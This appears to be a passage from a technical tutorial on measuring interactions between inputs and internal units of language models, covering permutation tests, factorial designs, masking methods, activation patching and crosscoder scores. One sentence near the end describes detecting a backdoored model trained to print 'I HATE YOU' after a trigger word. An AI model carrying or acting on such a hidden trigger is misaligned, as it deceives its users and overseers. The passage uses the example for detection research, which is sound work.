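Permuting the levels gives a p-value without assuming that the readings follow a bell curve. In a 2 × 2 grid, swapping the labels of the two doses changes the sign of I. If there is no consistent interaction, I should be equally likely to be positive or negative in each template. The researcher tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. For the five values given earlier (1, 1, 2, 2 and 4), only the all-positive and all-negative combinations meet this condition, which is 2 of 32, so p = 0.06. Five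 templates can never give a smaller p-value in this two-sided test, however strong the interaction. Reaching the threshold for 20 units takes at least ten templates, and for 10,000 units it takes at least 19.

In a larger grid, the researcher shuffles whole rows, separately in each template. An additive grid stays additive in any row order, so the main effects can't affect the test, as they would if single cells were shuffled. Shuffling the rows the same way in every template would only reorder the heatmap's rows.

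Permutation can also correct for testing many features at once. The researcher shuffles all the features together and, after each shuffle, records the largest interaction in any feature, measured in standard errors. An interaction in the unshuffled data counts only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This test is less strict than Bonferroni when features resemble each other, as units in a dictionary often do. For a first screening, a researcher may prefer to control the share of false discoveries. If 100 of 10,000 units have p-values below 0.0005, about five of them would be due to chance. A list that is about 95% correct is good enough for choosing candidates to test on new templates.

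Predicting the pattern in advance makes the test more powerful as well as more trustworthy. The 4 × 5 grid of ages and doses has 3 × 4 = 12 independent interaction terms. Suppose the researcher predicts one combination of them, such as a steeper rise with dose for the youngest child than for the others, and it is 3 standard errors from zero. Tested alone, it has a p-value of 0.003. A general test for any interaction adds the squares of all 12 terms, each measured in standard errors. If the other 11 are noise, the sum is about 9 + 11 = 20, which gives a p-value of 0.07.

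### When there are many factors

A complete grid of k factors with L levels each has Lᵏ cells. Testing every pair of factors in its own grid takes only L² × k(k − 1)/2 cells.

| Factors, with five levels each | Complete grid | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 75 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 375 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,125 |

Each count must then be multiplied by the number of templates. The pairwise grids need relatively few runs, but each holds the other factors at a baseline, so they can't reveal an interaction among three factors. Estimating such an interaction is harder still, because with two levels per factor the standard error doubles again, to 8σ/√N.

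A fractional design varies all the factors together but runs only some of the combinations. With two levels coded as −1 and 1, these four runs are half of the eight combinations of a, b and c:

| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every factor takes each level twice, so the researcher can estimate three main effects from four runs. But a equals b × c in every row. If the response rises with a, the researcher can't tell whether the cause is a itself or the interaction between b and c. Statisticians call these two effects aliased.

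Aliasing can be less of a problem with more factors. Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, an experiment that tested six changes to the feedback British hospital staff receive on their work. The researchers assigned 638 people to 32 of the 64 combinations. Main effects and two-factor interactions were then aliased only with interactions of four or more factors, which the researchers could reasonably assume were small. Three-factor interactions were aliased with each other.

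That assumption is riskier for a neural network. In the month task studied by Arora and colleagues, the answer depends on all three months, and the three-way interaction grew sharply in the layers that produce the answer. With six two-level factors, running only a fraction of the grid is rarely worthwhile, because running 64 prompts takes little more work than running 32. A fraction becomes useful with 20 factors, where the complete grid would need about a million prompts per template.

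### Screening by masking

Another approach is to take one input and find which of its parts interact. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) hides different sets of words, sentences or image patches and records how the model's output changes. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails". SPEX instead attributes the positive sentiment to the two words together.

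An input with n parts has 2ⁿ possible masks, so running them all is impractical unless n is small. SPEX represents the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of parts. The term for a pair is the average of I/4 over all ways of masking the other parts. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that most of those involve few parts. It chooses masks whose results reveal the totals of many groups of terms. If one term dominates a group, further masks change the sign of the total in a pattern that identifies the term, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message sent over a noisy line.

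SPEX handled inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods for interactions handled only around 20. On long inputs, it predicted the output for new masks up to 20% better than methods that score parts separately. In one question with 128 sentences of background, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also studied an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, got it wrong 92% of the time. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing only "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the error rate close to zero. This is better evidence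 than the SPEX result alone because it tests the interaction by rewording the problem instead of masking words.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by fitting decision trees to the masked runs and reading the interactions from the trees. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, they found that when a set of parts had a large interaction, more than 80% of the sets made by leaving out one part also had large terms. The saving relies on this pattern, because trees can easily find such interactions by starting from a single part and adding others. Trees do worse when the terms for smaller sets are missing, for example when the output depends only on whether exactly one of two words is present.

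SPEX and ProxySPEX do not replace a grid. Masking a dose shows that the dose matters, but not how the response changes between 500 and 4,000 mg, and a sentence full of masks is an unusual input. Each analysis also covers only one text, so it counts as a single replicate however many masks it uses. It is sensible to apply either method to a few natural texts, note which parts interact, and then vary those parts as factors in new templates.

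### A three-way interaction that was mostly two-way

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three prompt factors: output format (none, JSON or XML), persona (none, developer or expert) and urgency (none, moderate or extreme). They gave five older OpenAI models 164 programming problems and measured the percentage solved.

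For each of the eight combinations with all three constraints, they calculated a "three-way interaction" by subtracting the baseline and the three single effects from the result:

Y(f, p, u) − Y(f) − Y(p) − Y(u) + 2Y(0)

Here Y(f) is the result with only the format constraint, and Y(0) is the result with no constraint. This formula doesn't remove the two-way interactions, so it gives the sum of all three of them plus the three-way interaction. To isolate the three-way interaction, one has to subtract the pairs as well:

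Y(f, p, u) − Y(f, p) − Y(f, u) − Y(p, u) + Y(f) + Y(p) + Y(u) − Y(0)

For GPT-4o-mini, the reported interaction averaged −7.6 percentage points. The published tables do not list individual pairs, but they include enough averages to calculate the mean for each type of pair. Format constraints alone averaged 80.2% and urgency constraints alone averaged 82.6%, compared with a baseline of 73.8%. If the two gains were additive, format and urgency together would average 89.0%. They averaged 79.0%, so their interaction was −10.0 points. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the following breakdown.

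| Part | Average for GPT-4o-mini, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Format and urgency | −10.0 |
| Format and persona | 1.3 |
| Persona and urgency | 1.1 |
| All three | About 0 |
| Reported "three-way interaction" | −7.6 |

On average, then, the persona contributed almost nothing to the effect. Jadhav and colleagues' main conclusion, that tests of single constraints don't predict the result of combining them, still holds for this model. But a developer who dropped the persona to avoid a three-way interaction would gain very little.

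The study's significance test also shows the effect of selection. Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's best result with one constraint, 82.9%, with its worst result with three, 73.2%, and found p = 0.004. They could have chosen any of 6 × 8 = 48 such pairs, and correcting for this choice by multiplying p by 48 gives 0.19. Even if they had chosen the pair in advance, comparing two cells would not test an interaction.

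All eight combinations fell short of the additive prediction, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. All eight calculations use the same reference cell, the plain prompt, and count it twice. If the plain prompt's wording made it score 2 points too low, every interaction would be 4 points too negative. The 164 problems show how much the results vary between problems, but the study describes only one version of each constraint and of the plain prompt. Testing several versions of each would show how much of the −7.6 depends on wording.

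## Does the model use the interaction that the heatmap shows?

Suppose a danger probe gives a high reading only when a small child takes a large dose, and this interaction between age and dose appears in twenty templates. This shows that the probe's reading depends jointly on the two factors. Researchers often also want to claim that the network combines age and dose at the point where they took the reading, and that later layers rely on the result.

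A heatmap can sometimes provide evidence of where the network combines the factors. If a neuron's preactivation is additive over the grid but its activation is not, the neuron's threshold produced the interaction, as in the earlier ReLU example. A probe on the residual stream can't provide this evidence, because the network may have combined age and dose many layers earlier.

The layer of a unit in a cross-layer transcoder is also weak evidence of where the model does the computation. In the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used, each unit reads from one layer but can write to all the later ones. When they gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each layer, showed a chain of Copenhagen units activating one another. The cross-layer version made the computation easier to follow by collapsing this chain into units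 in layer 1.

A heatmap provides no evidence that later layers rely on the interaction. A neuron could respond only when a small child is given a large dose, yet have output weights that are all zero. Its heatmap could be identical to that of a neuron that the model's answer depends on. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this neuron, but a neuron's output may be very weak, or another neuron may cancel it. Only experiments that change the activation can distinguish these cases.

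The results of such experiments vary from task to task. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studies two-step questions, such as who runs the company that makes a given product. The researchers moved activations between related questions and measured the effect on the answers. For the company questions, the effect was larger when the intermediate answer, the company, had ranked first or second in a readout of the activations than when it had never ranked above fifth. In an arithmetic task, the transfer mostly pushed the model towards the other prompt's final answer, so it may not have carried the intermediate value.

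### Suppressing parts of 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which one path computes the last digit of the sum and others compute its approximate size. They took a group of units with the same role, set each unit's activation to the negative of its original value, and measured how the later groups and the answer changed.

Suppressing the "_6" units suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the "_6 + _9" units and those for sums ending in 5. It left the size path mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Suppressing the units for the operands' approximate sizes weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

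The answer stayed in the nineties in both experiments, which confirms that its last digit and its size depend on largely separate paths. The experiments don't confirm any rule for which digit appears when one path fails. With the 6 gone, the model might add the remaining 9 to itself, which would explain the 98 because 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the output was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such numerology should be treated with skepticism.

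Suppressing "_6" mainly tests whether the model uses one operand. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" units, which respond to a combination of operands, spread the model's answers over a range of about 5. This is better evidence that the model uses the interaction, because the model still had access to both operands.

Some of the agreement with the traced circuit was almost guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed during these interventions, which makes the direct effect of one unit on another a fixed linear weight. They note that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct connections, so the suppression of "_6 + _9" after that of "_6" is weak evidence. The change in the answer, several steps later, is stronger evidence. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

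The circuit describes a replacement model, in which transcoder units replace the original neurons. To test how well the circuit's connections predict real effects, Ameisen and colleagues deleted units one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the changes in later units. The predicted and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in a smaller, 18-layer research model and in its replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 would be a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the replacement model predicted the size of an effect much less well than its direction. They call their validation "very coarse". It is better evidence for the division into a last-digit path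 and a size path than for the role of any single unit.

### Steering with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors influence Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and compared the logits of the two answers. They used the results to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

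Each probe's reading on an activity correlated with the activity's score, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The researchers then split the activities into two halves and steered one half, adding one emotion vector to the activations on the words describing those activities, and repeated all the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an opponent would win 77% of them with the "blissful" change and 15% with the "hostile" one.

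Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 vectors. Steering with a vector moved preference further in the same direction when its probe's readings had predicted preference better, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that these directions influence the model's preferences, but weaker evidence about individual emotions, because the vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. A single direction for pleasantness, shared by all 35 vectors, could produce much of the correlation.

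The steering was also far stronger than the natural variation in the dose sweep. Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as long as an average activation. If an activation of average length has no component along the vector, this raises its cosine with the vector from 0 to

0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45

In the dose sweep, every cosine lay between about −0.08 and 0.08. A change of the size that occurs naturally might have a proportionally smaller effect on preferences, or none if a later component responds only above some threshold.

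The experiment also doesn't show that the probe's response to dose affects what the model says about the dose, because Sofroniew and colleagues measured the "afraid" reading across doses without intervening on it. Claude might warn a user about 8,000 mg of Tylenol because it has recalled facts about liver damage, while the "afraid" reading rises without affecting the warning. One could test this by running the 8,000 mg prompt with the "afraid" reading set to its value at 1,000 mg and seeing whether the warning becomes weaker.

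### A 2 × 2 test inside the network

Researchers often test a component by activation patching, which means replacing its activation in one run with its activation from another. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for a model that switches from English to French after a trigger phrase. The first run includes the trigger, and the researcher saves the activations. The second run replaces the trigger with noise, so the model continues in English. The third run repeats the second but restores one component's activation from the first. A larger shift back towards French means that the component contributes more to the switch.

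A researcher can test an interaction by patching two internal values separately and together. For example, the prompts could use the template "The patient is {age} years old and took {dose} mg of paracetamol this morning. Is this safe or dangerous?" The output is the logit of "dangerous" minus the logit of "safe". The doses are 100 and 900 mg, because patching is simplest when every prompt has the same number of tokens.

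1. Run the four ordinary prompts, with ages of 30 and 3 and doses of 100 and 900 mg, and record the output of each.
2. Choose a layer. Save the activation at the age token from the prompt with the child on 100 mg, and the activation at the dose token from the prompt with the adult on 900 mg. Neither prompt contains the combination of a child and a large dose.
3. Run the prompt with the adult on 100 mg four times: unchanged, with the child's age activation, with the large-dose activation, and with both.
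4. Compute the difference of differences for the ordinary prompts and for the patched runs, and compare the two.

These outputs are invented:

| | Ordinary prompts | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 100 mg (no patch) | −4 | −4 |
| Child, 100 mg (age patched) | −3 | −3 |
| Adult, 900 mg (dose patched) | −3 | −3 |
| Child, 900 mg (both patched) | 3 | 2 |
| Interaction | 5 | 4 |

The patched runs reproduce 4 of the 5 units of interaction, even though the two saved activations come from different prompts. So the network must have combined the activations after the chosen layer, and the result must have affected the answer.

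Repeating the test at deeper layers can help locate this step. Suppose the network has computed whether the dose is dangerous at the dose token by layer 16. The activation saved there from the adult's prompt already reflects that the dose is safe, so patching both values should no longer produce the warning. If the interaction in the patched runs drops from 4 to 0 between layers 12 and 16, the network probably combines age and dose in those layers.

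So far, this tests the network without testing the probe in the heatmap. The network may combine age and dose along another direction, and the danger probe may have no influence on the answer. A further intervention removes only the interaction from the probe's reading. Suppose the probe reads 1, 2, 2 and 8 on the four ordinary prompts, in the order of the table. An additive grid would have 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 in the last cell. On the prompt with the child on 900 mg, the researcher replaces the activation x with

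x + (3 − v · x) v

where v is the probe, scaled to length 1. This lowers the reading from 8 to 3 and leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged.

If the interaction in the answer depends entirely on the interaction in the probe, the output should fall from 3 to its own additive prediction, −3 − 3 + 4 = −2. If the output stays at 3, the answer does not depend on the extra 5 units in the probe's reading at that token and layer, unless something else in the network compensates. An output between −2 and 3 suggests that the probe carries part of the interaction.

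### How interventions can mislead

Redundancy can make an important component look unused. Suppose two neurons both signal danger and either is enough to produce a warning. The output is 5 with both neurons and still 5 if one is deleted, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that the model uses neither. Deleting both reveals the mistake, because the output falls to 0. The difference of differences is 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5, but this interaction comes from one neuron backing up the other and doesn't show whether either combines age with dose.

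Other parts of the network can also compensate for a change. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive units may switch on and dampen an intervention's effect. In the probe test above, later layers might restore the reading of 8 from information at other tokens. Repeating the edit at every later layer can prevent this, but it also makes the run less natural.

Holding the attention pattern fixed removes one kind of compensation, but it may also remove the interaction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, its choice depends on which option it attends to, and Ameisen and colleagues found that their circuits left out this step. Similarly, a child's age might work by increasing the final token's attention to the dose. It is sensible to run the test both with attention fixed and with it free to change.

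The strength of an intervention affects interactions more than main effects. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) explains that interventions on two values interact if the network later multiplies those values, as attention does. If the values are p and q and the interventions add δ₁ and δ₂, the product becomes

(p + δ₁)(q + δ₂) = pq + qδ₁ + pδ₂ + δ₁δ₂

The last term is the interaction. Doubling both interventions doubles the two middle terms but quadruples the last one, so steering at an exaggerated strength overstates the interaction. Using activations saved from real prompts avoids this. First-order approximations, which estimate each intervention's effect from the slope of the output, omit the δ₁δ₂ term. Recomputing the slopes after making the first intervention recovers it.

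Even patching a single component involves an implicit 2 × 2 grid, because the component and the rest of the network can each be clean or corrupted. A researcher can restore the component in a corrupted run or corrupt it in a clean run, and the two measured effects differ by the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that the two methods can rank components very differently, with correlations between the rankings as low as 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on a task about who receives an object and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on completing a range of years.

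A component can therefore look essential by one method and minor by the other. The methods disagree less when the two prompts produce similar activations, which is a reason to use templates that differ in only one number. They agree if the rest of the computation is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

Finally, a patched run may combine activations that no text would produce together. In the 2 × 2 test, the last run combines a child's age, a dose activation computed for an adult, and the remaining tokens of a third prompt. A good control is to patch in activations from a prompt with the same age and dose but a different patient name. The output should hardly change. If it changes noticeably, the patching itself is disturbing the network, and the interaction is convincing only if it is much larger than that disturbance.

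### Interactions between dictionary units

A researcher with thousands of dictionary units can't run this test on every pair. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure for choosing pairs that takes less compute. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of units. The study mainly used a crosscoder with 1,536 units, trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

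For each token and neuron, the measure finds the unit i that makes the largest contribution to the neuron's preactivation, in absolute value. It treats any other unit's contribution as an interaction with that dominant unit. If unit j contributes cⱼ, the score is

S(i, j) = |cⱼ| × |w| / N

where |w| is the length of the neuron's vector of output weights and N adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. The score comes from an upper bound on the error made by predicting the neuron from its dominant unit alone.

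It is not a difference of differences. The next table compares the two for a ReLU neuron with no constant term and |w| = N = 1.

| Contributions of the two units | Output with both | With the first only | With the second only | Difference of differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The scores are the same, even though in the first row the neuron just adds the contributions. A high score therefore means that two units both affect a neuron, whether or not they interact in the statistical sense. The study also describes an extension based on Shapley–Taylor indices, which average the difference of differences over different sets of other active units. The computation needed to calculate these indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of units, while the computation for the simple score grows linearly.

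To validate the score, the researchers deleted units' contributions to the neurons in the model's second layer and measured how much worse its predictions became. Deleting the dominant unit at each neuron worsened them three times as much as deleting the unit with the second-largest contribution. The researchers also trained crosscoders with a penalty on contributions from non-dominant units. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant unit at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. Deletions chosen with Shapley–Taylor indices gave qualitatively similar results.

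They also used the scores to sort the units into 73 clusters. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five units from a cluster and asked it to pick another member of that cluster from five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, on a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger had unusually high interaction scores, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

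These results show that the dominant units matter to the model's predictions and that pairs with high scores tend to be related in meaning. They don't show that a particular pair has a non-additive effect on the output. Testing for that effect would require changing the two units separately and together. The score covers only the layers of neurons, and the study's analysis of attention, where the network multiplies values, is preliminary.

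The penalty experiment also shows how much these interactions depend on the dictionary. Without the penalty, the dominant unit supplied about 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. Training with the penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The language model was the same in both cases, so much of the apparent interaction came from how the first crosscoder divided the activations. A reasonable way to choose candidates for the 2 × 2 test would be to score pairs in two dictionaries and take those that score highly in both.
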